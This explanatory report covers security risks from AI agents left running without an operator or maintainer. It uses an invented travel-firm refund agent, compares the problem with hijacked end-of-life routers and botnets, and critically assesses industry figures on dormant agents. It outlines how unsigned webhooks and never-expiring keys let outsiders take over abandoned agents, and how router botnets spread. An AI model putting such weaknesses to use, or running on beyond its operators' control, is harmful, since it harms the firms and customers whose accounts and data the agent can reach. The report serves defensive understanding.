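# Security risks from AI agents left running without an owner or maintainer

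## What is an orphaned or unmaintained AI agent, and how does one come about?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records and move data between systems. Once set up, an agent can run without the people who built it or were responsible for it. The employee who started it may resign, the contractor who wrote it may move to other work, or the firm that used it may close. The agent may keep running, or remain able to start, with its original access. An attacker can then take it over with little chance of being noticed, and the agent can also do damage without an attacker.

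People already keep using routers and other devices past their end of support, the date after which the maker issues no more security patches. Unmaintained agents are only partly comparable, because a router has one fixed job, while an agent has credentials for other systems and its model determines how to use them as it runs.

### What an agent consists of, and who stands behind it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional programs. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent acts directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking website. It can also work from vague instructions, while a traditional program, such as one that sorts a list, needs exact ones.

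In an invented example, a contractor builds a refund agent for a travel firm with six staff. Customers request refunds by writing to the firm's refunds address or filling in a cancellation form on its website. The agent reads each request, looks up the booking, applies the firm's cancellation rules, refunds up to €500 through the firm's payment company and replies to the customer. It passes larger claims to the office manager.

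The firm rents the model, which does the reading and deciding, for a small fee per call. The contractor has written a loop, a program that sends the model the customer's request and the firm's instructions, receives a proposed action, carries it out, returns the result and asks for the next step, until nothing remains to do. The loop has tools for searching bookings, issuing refunds and sending mail. A memory file of earlier cases helps the model understand a customer's second message. An incoming email or a request to the web address behind the cancellation form triggers the agent. Everything except the model runs on a rented cloud server.

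The agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a program use another system. This agent has one each for the mailbox, the booking system, the payment account and the model. The €500 limit is written only in the agent's instructions, and the payment key would allow any sum.

*Much Ado About Autonomy* describes an agent as a small set of components (a model, a loop that calls it, tools), none of which is "the agent" in any meaningful sense. Mondaq's summary of Singapore's official framework for agents adds instructions, memory and the ability to plan to the list. For abandonment, an agent's credentials matter more than any of these. *Securing Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) points out that an agent cannot answer a multi-factor prompt, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. It therefore logs in with keys and tokens that people rarely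 replace, and such a key still works after the person who issued it has gone.

The refund agent involves four parties. The contractor is the developer, who writes and updates the software. The operator is the travel firm, in practice its office manager, who started the agent and is responsible for what it does. The model provider sells access to the language model, and the host rents out the server. The provider and the host can see that the bills are being paid, but neither can easily tell whether anybody at the travel firm still reads what the agent sends out.

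Large organisations make a similar division in their records. Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, distinguishes between an agent's "owners", who look after configuration and technical matters, and its "sponsors". Owners are optional, but whoever creates an agent's identity must name at least one sponsor, according to Semperis, a security company. A business can therefore follow the rules and still run an agent with no named technical administrator.

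### Orphaned, unmaintained, dormant

An orphaned agent can still act but has no operator who watches it and could stop it. An unmaintained agent runs on software that no longer receives security fixes. A dormant agent is enabled but has not run for a set period, such as 60 days. People often confuse the three, but any one can occur without the others.

| Agent | Orphaned? | Unmaintained? | Dormant (60 days)? |
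|---|---|---|---|
| Files a tax report every quarter; the finance manager checks each one and a supplier updates the software | No | No | Yes, for part of each quarter |
| Sorts support tickets all day on a well-kept commercial platform; the employee who set it up has left | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts a hobbyist's mail every morning, using free software whose author has given up | No | Yes | No |
| Prototype from a finished project, on old software, untouched for a year but still enabled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

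Industry usage is looser. Microsoft's customer notice *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) uses "ownerless" for agents whose creators have left the organisation. *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, a guide to managing agents on Microsoft's systems, classes an agent as orphaned if it has no assigned owner, its owner or sponsor has left, its maker has left, its environment has been deleted, or it has been inactive for a long time.

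How recently an AI agent ran is a poor guide to whether anyone maintains it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports on a survey by the firm Arrakis Security that measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, and notes that some agents run only monthly or quarterly. With a 60-day threshold, a quarterly agent that works properly would count as inactive for about the last month of every quarter. The opposite error is probably worse, because an orphaned agent that runs every day never appears on a list of inactive agents.

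An agent can be orphaned even when its records name someone responsible for it. Semperis explains that if a company disables a sponsor's account without deleting it, the agent still appears to have someone in charge and is left out of the count of unmanaged agents on Entra's overview page. This report's definition therefore depends on whether anyone watches the agent and could stop it.

### What the refund agent can reach as its people go

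While everyone responsible for it is still there, the refund agent can read the refunds mailbox, search every booking, pay out from the firm's account, call the model and consult its memory of past cases. The contractor installs patches. The office manager reviews the log on Fridays and knows how to shut down the server.

Then the contract ends, and the firm does not renew it. Volunteers still publish patches for the free software the contractor built the loop on, but nobody installs them on this server. The agent is now unmaintained but not orphaned, since the office manager still reads the log. Its four credentials still open the same four systems. If anything, the exposure has grown, because the contractor may have kept copies of the keys and nobody has replaced them.

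Eighteen months later the firm stops trading. The staff leave, and the owner cancels the office lease and the phones but forgets the server, for which the firm had paid two years ahead. Now the agent is orphaned as well. What it can reach depends on which accounts happen to lapse first:

- The booking system was a monthly subscription and goes within weeks. From then on the agent's searches fail, and its instructions do not cover that case. It may turn down every claim, or judge claims from the customer's email alone.
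- The mailbox and the website last until the firm's domain name expires the following spring, so both triggers still work.
- The model answers for as long as the company card does.
- The payment key works until the payment company or the bank closes the account, and until then the agent can pay out whatever the account still covers.
- The memory file, with customers' names and travel plans, stays on the server until the host wipes it.

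No one has decided any of this. Each date comes from a billing arrangement that somebody made for another reason.

### Routes to abandonment

Security writers most often trace orphaned agents to an employee's departure. The company usually closes the employee's own account promptly because it has a procedure for that. But the accounts and keys that the employee created for programs, such as a token for a build script or a key for a chatbot, rarely go through any formal off-boarding, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About*. They keep working, often with the same privileges and no expiry date.

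The problem is worse when the company never knew about the agent. Obsidian Security gives the example of a finance analyst who, to solve a real problem, connects an automated workflow to the customer database and a cloud storage bucket without telling the security team. Such an agent is orphaned as soon as its builder leaves, and it isn't in any inventory that would prompt the company to look for it.

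Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that workflows in Power Automate can fail after their owner leaves if they use connections tied to that person's account. Closing a person's account may therefore stop an agent that uses their login, but an agent with its own key keeps running.

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) repeats the common advice that agents should act under their own identities instead of impersonating their users, because it is often impossible to tell from today's logs whether an agent or a person took an action. This advice seems right, but an agent with its own identity keeps its access when a colleague's account closes, so closing the account no longer happens to shut the agent off. South proposes a formal off-boarding process that deletes the agent's identity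 from every connected system, because an identity that is only revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships.

An agent can lose its operator without anyone leaving the organization, as when a project ends and the team moves to the next one but leaves the agent enabled. Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* describes this happening to applications that companies set up for a single task and forget once it is complete. Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis Security, told Pogorelec that when an agent falls out of use "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an owner, an operator and a business purpose before an agent gets any credentials. It also describes withdrawing an agent's authority as harder than off-boarding a person, who has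 a single leaving date. An agent's authority should be withdrawn after any of many events, including a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a change of model or a leaked key.

Much of this testimony comes from security companies that sell fixes for the problem, namely Arrakis, Semperis, Obsidian and Borah's employer, Akto. Their claims about how common such agents are should therefore be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt the mechanism they describe, since Microsoft's own documentation supports it and anyone who has issued a key without an expiry date can check it.

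When a start-up fails, what happens to its agents depends on the start-up's role. If it ran agents for customers on its own servers, the agents stop when the servers shut down. If it sold software that customers run themselves, their agents keep working but no longer get patches from the start-up. If it was the operator, as the travel firm was, its agent is orphaned and keeps running for as long as the bills are paid.

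Many developers build agents on open-source frameworks, which are free code that supplies the agent's loop and its connections to common tools. Sometimes one or two volunteers maintain such a framework in their spare time. If they lose interest, every agent built on it becomes unmaintained at about the same time, so their departure can have a wider effect than a company's bankruptcy. The agents still have operators, but the operators may not find out, because volunteers have no duty to announce an end of support and may never quite decide to end it.

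Finally, an agent can be orphaned when its operator dies or loses the secret key that controls it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) examines this case for agents that live on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers keep and no single party can switch off. Some of these agents hold their own money and pay for their own computing. The key is the owner's only means of control. Control can also end when the owner is an online collective whose members drift away. The ledger does not record the change, and the agent keeps operating: "the wallet still pays, the loop still runs". The owner no longer monitors or corrects the agent, so Hu and Fangting expect its behaviour to drift from its original purpose.

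The paper is a work of speculative design that includes a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and it treats a world full of such agents as a possible future. The infrastructure for them already exists. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents that have their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise funds and create successor agents.

### Zittrain's warning of 2024

The Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had raised the general worry two years earlier in an *Atlantic* article, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, discusses the argument in detail. Zittrain names three qualities that make a system more of an agent: it works out for itself how to reach a general goal, it acts outside the chat window, and its user can set it going and forget it.

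Zittrain explains the third with an analogy from physics. In Aristotle's account, a thing moves only while something pushes it, whereas in Newton's it keeps moving until something stops it. Most online services are Aristotelian because somebody has to keep paying for them. Those payments act as a checkpoint and leave a trail back to a person if there is trouble. An agent can be set up to run without further payments, and "whoever got it started might be long gone". A person could buy ten years of computing in advance, much as people reserve a domain name, or set up an endowment to keep a program running on a blockchain. In one of Zittrain's examples, somebody with a grudge puts $500 into an agent that harasses a named person wherever they appear online, then forgets the quarrel while the agent continues.

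Abandoned agents would resemble space junk, which nobody is responsible for clearing and which multiplies through collisions. Zittrain adds that no inventory exists of where people have embedded these models, who set them up or what they expected them to do. Labelling agents when they are deployed would be far easier than finding them after something goes wrong.

In 2024 this was a forecast, and Zittrain's precedents were simpler programs: the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988 well beyond its author's intentions, and two booksellers' pricing rules, which pushed a used book on Amazon to about $2.4 million while neither seller was monitoring them. The cases that security firms have described since then mostly involve business agents that nobody meant to leave running, rather than agents set up to pursue a grudge or given money to keep running. They also show that payment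 works as a checkpoint when one person pays for one agent and sees the charge each month, but not when a company pays for all its agents from a single account, because the bill then gives nobody a reason to check whether a particular agent is still needed.

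## What happened when connected devices and software outlived their support?

Home and small-office routers provide the longest record of what happens to connected devices after their makers stop supporting them. Criminals have rented out hijacked routers for about two decades, and Russian and Chinese state hackers have used them too. Some attacks that people blamed on obsolete software, most famously WannaCry in 2017, mostly hit supported computers whose owners had not installed a fix.

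### From the last patch to the rental market

After support for a router ends, the manufacturer no longer even monitors it for defects, according to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners. The router keeps working as before. Some manufacturers never publish an end-of-support date. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026), a study of attacks on routers, firewalls and similar equipment, found vendors' information on this inconsistent and sometimes missing, so it classified any product without an update for five years as end-of-life.

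After support ends, a flaw becomes public, or attackers start using one that has been public for years. D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of cheap routers, declared several of its DSL models end-of-life in 2020. In November 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that watches for attacks, saw attackers using a flaw in those routers, according to TechNadu's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Legacy D-Link DSL Router Models Requires Device Replacement*. The flaw is in the page where the routers store their network settings, and it lets an outsider run commands on the router. D-Link no longer develops software for these models, so the owner's only real remedy is to buy another router.

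The vulnerable routers are easy to find. IPv4, the older and still common kind of internet address, allows only about four billion addresses, so a program can try them all and record which ones respond like the router model it is looking for.

*More Than 4,000 Legacy Routers Compromised by AryStinger* (2026), by the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab, describes how routers are added to the AryStinger botnet, a set of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. A flaw in the router lets the attacker run a short script that downloads and starts the malicious program. The program sends the router's details to the attacker's server and receives an identification number in return. It then opens a remote login so that the attacker can return, and requests tasks to carry out.

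The router program also replaces itself whenever the attacker issues a new version. XLab collected 32 versions after first detecting it on March 12, 2026.

An attacker can use the routers directly or rent them out, usually as proxies, which pass on other people's traffic so that it seems to come from the router's own address. *Classic Rock* (2025), a report by the research team at the American telecoms company Lumen, describes one such service, 5socks. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and received the address of a hijacked router for 24 hours. Before the sale, the site told them whether the address was on any block list. The connection had no password, so anyone who found it could use it for free. Lumen could not work out how the operators profited from leaving it open.

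### Why owners rarely notice, and who bears the cost

Most owners don't know that support has ended. Routers often stay in service for six, eight or even ten years, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*. Tay, a researcher quoted there, says "there isn't like a giant warning label that flashes up". A phone that old would feel slow, but owners have little reason to think about a router that still connects.

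The infection is also hard to notice. Malwarebytes' *Thousands of D-Link routers under control of AryStinger botnet* (2026) lists the signs an owner might notice: a slightly slower connection, an occasional failed page load, and bursts of outgoing traffic at odd hours. Most people would blame their internet provider for any of these. The attacker has a reason to keep the router working well, because a proxy that keeps disconnecting is worth less to a customer.

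Some owners miss even obvious signs that a device has been compromised. Around 2016, intruders gave thousands of Ubiquiti routers new names that warned of a security problem, including one containing "DUPE-PASSWORD". In 2025, Censys' *Internet Archaeology* reported that internet scans still found routers with nearly all the known variants of these names. The scans cannot prove that each router had kept its name for all nine years, but some owners evidently never look at the settings page.

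Researchers can miss an infection too. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that AVrecon, a program that hijacked home and small-office routers, had largely escaped public attention for two years. It supplied the hijacked routers to SocksEscort, a rental service that had been in business for 12 years.

Much of the harm falls on people with no connection to the router's owner. Banks and websites try to block traffic from suspicious places, such as known data centres or distant countries, but attackers can avoid those blocks by sending traffic through a hijacked home router. Popular detection tools flagged only about 10% of the 5socks addresses as malicious. Customers used the addresses to commit advertising fraud, guess passwords, and flood websites with traffic until the sites failed.

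In a later survey of the proxy trade, Lumen described a fraud run by a criminal in Vietnam, who had left a working folder open to the internet. The folder held more than 2,000 rows of stolen credit card details and scripts that picked out proxies with a clean reputation, first in the United States and then in particular states, so that a purchase on a Texan's card would seem to come from Texas. The case shows how criminals use home internet addresses, but it is little evidence of how they take over routers, because the proxy services in the folder drew mostly on phones and television boxes with hidden software rather than on old routers.

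The owner can be harmed too. Malwarebytes points out that police or an internet provider may trace a crime to the owner's address, and that someone who controls a router can redirect the household's browsing to fake websites. Still, most of the benefit of replacing the router goes to strangers, so the owner has little incentive to pay for a new one while the old one works.

### Anyproxy, AryStinger and a Chinese state botnet

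The longest-running case on record is Anyproxy and 5socks, two websites that sold access to older routers. In May 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three Russians and a Kazakhstani for running them. 5socks advertised more than 7,000 proxies at $9.95 to $110 a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted*, and the four men are believed to have made more than $46 million. The only evidence given for the service's age is its slogan, "Working since 2004!". If that is true, the income averages a little over $2 million a year. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

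Lumen's researchers saw an average of about 1,000 hijacked devices a week contacting the control servers. The devices were spread over more than 80 countries, with more than half in the United States. The researchers think the true number was below the 7,000 advertised, although a single telecoms company sees only part of the internet's traffic.

The operators do not seem to have needed much skill. Lumen found no sign that they used zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about, and believes they relied on methods that had been public for years. The Record's *Three Russians, one Kazakhstani charged in takedown of Anyproxy and 5socks botnets* reported that an FBI alert that week named end-of-life routers as their main target. Devices stayed in the botnet for little more than a week on average. Restarting a router often clears this kind of malware, but the flaw remains and the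 attacker can infect the router again.

AryStinger is more recent and has a different purpose. XLab counted at least 4,300 infected routers in its June 2026 report, almost half of them in South Korea and nearly a third in China. Most were D-Link models, chiefly the DIR-850L. The attackers used two published flaws, one from 2013 in Linksys routers and one from 2016 in D-Link routers. News reports have tended to stress the 2013 flaw, although it is not the one in the D-Link routers.

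The AryStinger routers mostly do reconnaissance. The attacker splits a large search into small pieces and gives each router one piece. When XLab infected its own test router, the router received an order to guess seven-character website names under .ba, the national domain of Bosnia and Herzegovina, starting at guess number 11,654,000,000. The attacker can use a list of the names that exist to find possible targets, and the organisations on it would see only scattered queries from homes in Seoul or Stockholm. Later versions can also use the router as a proxy.

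XLab's count covers only routers built on one family of chips widely used from about 2012 to 2015. A second version of the malware attacks network storage boxes through a flaw from 2025, and XLab cannot count those.

States use the same kind of equipment. In January 2024 the FBI reported that it had disrupted the KV botnet, which the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon used to hide where its attacks came from. The Maryland Department of Information Technology (2024) said the botnet consisted largely of home and small-office routers that had reached end of life and could no longer be patched. These routers appeal to spies for much the same reason they appeal to card thieves, since an attack on an American power company looks less suspicious if it comes from an American home.

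### Missing fixes and uninstalled fixes

A known flaw can stay open because the maker has stopped writing patches or because the owner has not installed them. Automatic updates do not help in the first case, such as when a router's maker no longer supports it. The travel firm's refund agent was an example of the second. Volunteers kept publishing patches for its software, but nobody installed them on the server, so a longer support period would not have helped.

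WannaCry is the best-known attack that people wrongly cite as a case of software outliving its support. It was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, and it spread from machine to machine by itself. On May 12, 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services, and health officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Many reports blamed Windows XP, an operating system that Microsoft had stopped supporting three years earlier.

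*Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and that only a minority ran the older Windows XP. All of the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps. The health service's technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch, but it had no power to make them do it. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

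Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, also found that most WannaCry attacks were aimed at Windows 7, which accounted for 98.4% of those its software detected, Computerworld reported. That figure covers attacks that Kaspersky blocked on its customers' computers, not the computers that WannaCry locked. Costin Raiu, who ran the company's research team, said XP was nearly absent because the attack code did not work reliably on it and sometimes crashed the machine. XP's owners were lucky, since their system had the same flaw.

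Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP on the day of the attack. It was already making such patches for companies that paid for extended support. So a fix is sometimes missing because of a commercial decision, which the maker can reverse, at least while it exists and still has engineers who know the product.

KadNap, often cited as another case of uninstalled fixes, is less clear-cut. The botnet, which Lumen described in March 2026, held about 14,000 devices a day, mainly routers made by the Taiwanese company Asus. About 60% of the devices were in the United States, and a service called Doppelganger rented them out. Ars Technica's *14,000 routers are infected by malware that's highly resistant to takedowns* (2026) reports that Lumen researcher Chris Formosa said the malware got in through flaws that owners had left unpatched and thought zero-days unlikely, which suggests fixes existed.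 But Lumen's later survey of the proxy trade names KadNap as an example of the smaller botnets, whose operators go after end-of-life devices as well as unpatched ones. Lumen has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say what share of the owners could have protected their devices by installing an update.

Even AryStinger may be partly a case of owners not installing fixes that existed. The D-Link flaw became public in 2016, only a year or so after the chips in these routers were at their most popular, and D-Link was probably still supporting some of the models. Owners who updated then would be safe from that flaw today. A router can go through both failures in turn, when its owner ignores a fix for years and then support ends, after which new flaws go unfixed.

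Some attacks don't need a software flaw. Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. That October, its traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and cut off access to Twitter and Netflix for many Americans. Mirai's author published the code, and other people have reused it since. A Chinese company's botnet of more than 260,000 devices ran malware based on Mirai, according to SecuriTricks' *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024).

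Attackers still use default passwords to break into devices ten years after Mirai. On July 13, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in more than a dozen countries published *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting*, a warning about hackers from Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. These hackers have been breaking into network equipment for over a decade, including in the energy, finance and health sectors. They mainly search for routers that accept a common or default password for SNMP, a system for managing network equipment remotely. They then make the router copy its configuration into a file and send it to them. The file may contain more passwords.

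The attackers only occasionally exploit a software flaw. The advisory names two, both in Cisco equipment. One dates from 2008 and affects only end-of-life devices, and the other dates from 2018. The advice to owners includes replacing unsupported routers, but most of it concerns settings, which an owner can also get wrong on a new router. This campaign is therefore not evidence about expired products, despite headlines about "old routers".

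VulnCheck's figures give a rough idea of how much end of support matters across the field. In 2025 the company added 181 flaws in routers, firewalls and similar equipment to its list of flaws that attackers had used. Of these, 42.5% were in products at or probably at the end of life, and 53% were in supported products. Among the 35 flaws that botnets used, 21 were in products at or probably at the end of life (60%, though the report's headline gives 65%), and 10 were in supported ones. Ransomware attacks used seven flaws, all in business equipment, and botnets used none of those seven. Botnet operators seem to want large numbers of cheap devices that nobody watches, while ransomware gangs seem to want a way into a company that can pay.

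### How often does an unsupported device get hijacked?

Nobody has a good estimate of the risk to a single unsupported router. VulnCheck counted flaws, and one flaw may expose a hundred routers or a million. Calculating the risk would require knowing how many unsupported routers are in use and how many of them have been taken over by attackers, and the estimates of both are poor.

In *The Last of the Apaches*, Arakas, Pallis and colleagues (2026) used internet-wide scans to examine 44.3 million machines running any of six popular server programs, such as the web servers Apache and Nginx. More than 6 million of them, about one in seven, ran at least one version that its developers no longer supported. For PHP, a language behind many websites, the share was 61%. The numbers did not fall steadily over the 15 months of the study, partly because more versions kept losing support while old ones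 stayed in use.

These figures measure exposure, and Arakas and colleagues say it is unclear how much of it leads to break-ins. They matched version numbers against lists of known flaws and found more than 523,000 machines running an unsupported version of Apache with a flaw rated critical. Some of those machines may be safe, because some operating system suppliers repair old programs themselves without changing the main version number.

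Counts of hijacked devices vary even more. Dutch police put the proxy service ASOCKS at 17 million addresses when they took it down in 2026, while Lumen had been seeing 100,000 to 200,000 victims. Reselling may explain part of the gap, because these services offer each other's devices as their own. Home internet addresses also change, so one router can appear as several over a month.

Anyone who relied only on CISA's official US list of exploited flaws would underestimate the danger of missing fixes. CISA generally adds a flaw only if the product's owner can do something about it, usually by installing a fix. VulnCheck points out that this tends to exclude flaws in abandoned products. Only 28% of the router and firewall flaws on CISA's list in the study affected end-of-life products.

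Some evidence also suggests that the danger begins before support ends. According to the FBI, many of the 260,000 devices in the botnet that used Mirai's code were probably still supported by their makers. Supported devices are more numerous, so they could make up most of a botnet even if each one were much safer than an expired one. The risks of supported and expired devices can't be compared without knowing how many of each are in use.

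SecurityScorecard's *Volt Typhoon Compromises 30% of Cisco RV320/325 Devices in 37 Days* gives the closest thing to a compromise rate for unsupported devices. The company's researchers observed 1,116 routers of two end-of-life Cisco models between December 1, 2023 and January 7, 2024, and found that 325 of them (29%) had been in regular contact with servers linked to Volt Typhoon, as Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Ramps Up Malicious Activity Against Critical Infrastructure* reported. That rate would be alarming if it held for old routers in general.

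The percentage almost certainly doesn't apply to unsupported devices in general, because SecurityScorecard picked these models knowing that Volt Typhoon was attacking them. The company also says only that the routers "may have been compromised". Dark Reading's account doesn't make clear whether the 1,116 were all the routers of this type that the company could see or only those with some connection to the botnet. If they were only the connected ones, the percentage would mean much less. A more useful study would choose several unsupported models regardless of whether anyone was attacking them, and follow a random sample of each for a year or two alongside supported models of similar age.

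## How many abandoned agents are there?

Nobody has counted the world's orphaned AI agents. Security companies have published figures on idle agents in their customers' systems, and surveys have asked managers whether they keep track of the agents they run. Together, these sources suggest that many unused agents still have working access to company data, but they don't show how many of those agents lack an operator.

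### What Arrakis Security measured

Arrakis Security's *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report* gives the most detailed figures. The company examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180.

Arrakis also looked at what could start these agents. Many have a webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request. Developers can block strangers' requests by requiring senders to sign each one with a secret code. But 24% of the dormant agents had a webhook that accepted unsigned requests from outside the organisation, according to 三村 (2026) in *AIエージェントの76％が60日以上未稼働、認証情報は有効なまま*, an article on a Japanese security news site. Since 76% of enabled agents were dormant, about 18% of enabled agents were both dormant and open to an outsider who found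 the right address.

Of all the agents, dormant or active, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, a category that also includes triggers that accept the same request twice or accept requests from addresses they should reject. Dormant agents therefore made up about four-fifths or more of the agents with unsecured triggers. But they were three-quarters of the whole sample, so these figures do not show that dormant agents were much worse protected than active ones.

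Nineteen percent of the agents used keys that never expire and were written directly into the agent's configuration. The share of all agents that were dormant, open to outsiders and equipped with permanent keys can't be estimated by multiplying again, because the same careless developer may well leave the webhook unsigned and paste in a permanent key. In that case, the true share would be higher than the product, which is about 3%.

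Arrakis found that 70% of agents had a connection it classed as sensitive, but that class includes AI services and marketing platforms as well as cloud storage. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many agents could reach customer records, for example.

### Why dormant agents are not a count of orphans

Some of the dormant agents were probably waiting for their next quarterly run, but quarterly schedules cannot explain most of the 76%. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so even if every agent in the sample had run once a quarter, only about a third would have been idle for more than 60 days on an average day.

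The 180-day figure is a better sign of disuse because it excludes agents that run every quarter, but it still includes some agents that people want. An agent that prepares an annual tax return is idle for most of the year, and one that waits for a server to fail may not run for several years.

A more serious problem is that Arrakis measured when agents ran, not whether they had an operator. If 10% of the dormant agents and 5% of the others had no operator, orphans would make up 0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 5%, or 8.8%, of all agents. If the shares were 80% and 20%, orphans would make up 65.6%. The Arrakis figures are compatible with either result.

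The study lasted twelve weeks, so Arrakis must have relied on older logs to find agents idle for 180 days. Pogorelec does not explain how Arrakis classified agents with no recorded run, and there may be many of those. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* found that nobody had ever used 65.4% of "agentic chatbots", although their access was still active. These are chat assistants, such as custom versions of ChatGPT, that an employee has connected to company systems.

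Token's figure counts chatbots that have never been used, so it does not measure the same thing as Arrakis's. It would include an unused chatbot made the day before, whose maker would probably still work at the organisation. Token does not state how many chatbots it examined or how old they were. An unused chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it, which limits the danger, although 28.8% of the agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation.

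Token and Arrakis both sell remedies for the problem they measure. Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) is Arrakis's own press release, so its appearance on a news site doesn't independently confirm the findings. A security firm's customers are also not a random sample. The figures would be too high for companies in general if customers bought the product because they had lost track of their agents, and too low if customers are more careful than most. The headline figure also depends on the threshold for dormancy, and would have been 44% instead of 76% at 180 days.

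### How many agents does a company have?

A percentage of agents means little without the total number of agents. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data that Nudge Security, another security firm, collected from its customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten.

One person could review seven agents in an afternoon, but might struggle to find them. The agents in Nudge's data ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of the organisations with agents used at least two, each with its own administration page. Many agents also work through the account of the employee who built them, so they are hard to pick out in the company's logs.

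Nudge's count covers agents that run on online platforms such as Zapier. A survey of these platforms would miss local agents, which run on an employee's computer and keep their settings in files scattered around it. Token found that 68.6% of its customers' agents were local. Local agents are probably orphaned less often, because an employee usually starts each task and the company takes the computer back when that employee leaves.

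*1.5 Million Unprotected AI Agents* (2026), a blog post with advice for people who run agents on websites, gives a far larger number. It calls these agents unmonitored, meaning that they are not listed in an inventory, their credentials are not narrowly limited and their actions are not recorded. All of this can be true of an agent whose operator regularly checks its work, so the figure is not a count of abandoned agents.

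Unmaintained agents are just as hard to count. Token reports that 81% of the agents its customers run with the big cloud companies use self-managed software, meaning that the customer looks after the code. Token calls these agents "unmanaged", but they may still be maintained. The customer has to install security fixes, as the travel firm had to after its contractor left, and many customers presumably do. The 81% is the share of agents that could become unmaintained if their operators neglect them, and the number that already have is unknown.

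### What companies report about inventories and retirement

Surveys of managers give indirect evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and only 21% said their organisation had a formal process for retiring agents. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, adds that 52% had a process for creating them and that 19% were highly confident their agents were fully retired when no longer needed. If companies are more likely to have a process for creating agents than for retiring them, unused agents should accumulate, which fits what Arrakis found.

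The survey's best-known result is that 82% of respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, half of them more than once. This doesn't show that 82% of organisations "have unknown AI agents" running now, as the press release claims, because the agents they discovered are no longer unknown. The result also counts organisations rather than agents, so a bank that found 500 agents and a shop that found one count equally.

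Simko, of Token Security, contrasts the 82% with the 68% who believed they had strong visibility of their agents, and calls the difference a "confidence gap". At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, but the two are compatible, since a company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. Token paid for the survey and helped write the questions, which is another reason for caution. The low figure for retirement processes seems more reliable than the claims about visibility, because a respondent can check whether a written procedure exists.

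According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 47% of organisations cannot reliably list all the agents they have deployed. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) also notes that many organisations struggle to say how many agents they run and who owns them.

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, the report behind that article, uses data from Microsoft's own tools rather than managers' answers. It found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with tools that require little or no programming. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had interacted with a user or run by itself at least once in the last 28 days of November 2025.

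This definition leaves out every agent that had been idle for longer, which Arrakis found to be the majority. It also counts orphaned agents that run every day as being in normal use. Microsoft could probably count idle agents from the same records, but *Cyber Pulse* gives no such figure. Its other widely quoted number, that 29% of employees have used AI agents their employer had not approved, comes from a survey of about 1,700 data security professionals, who are unlikely to be typical of employees in general.

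### Microsoft's search for agents with disabled owners

Microsoft (2026) lists orphaned agents among ten common problems it sees with customers' agents, and provides a query for detecting each problem that a customer's security team can run on its own records.

The orphan query, *AI Agents*, is a few lines long. It first lists all enabled user accounts in the organisation. It then takes the latest record of each agent, drops deleted agents, and keeps those whose owner is not among the enabled accounts. The output gives each agent's name, status, creator, owner and creation date.

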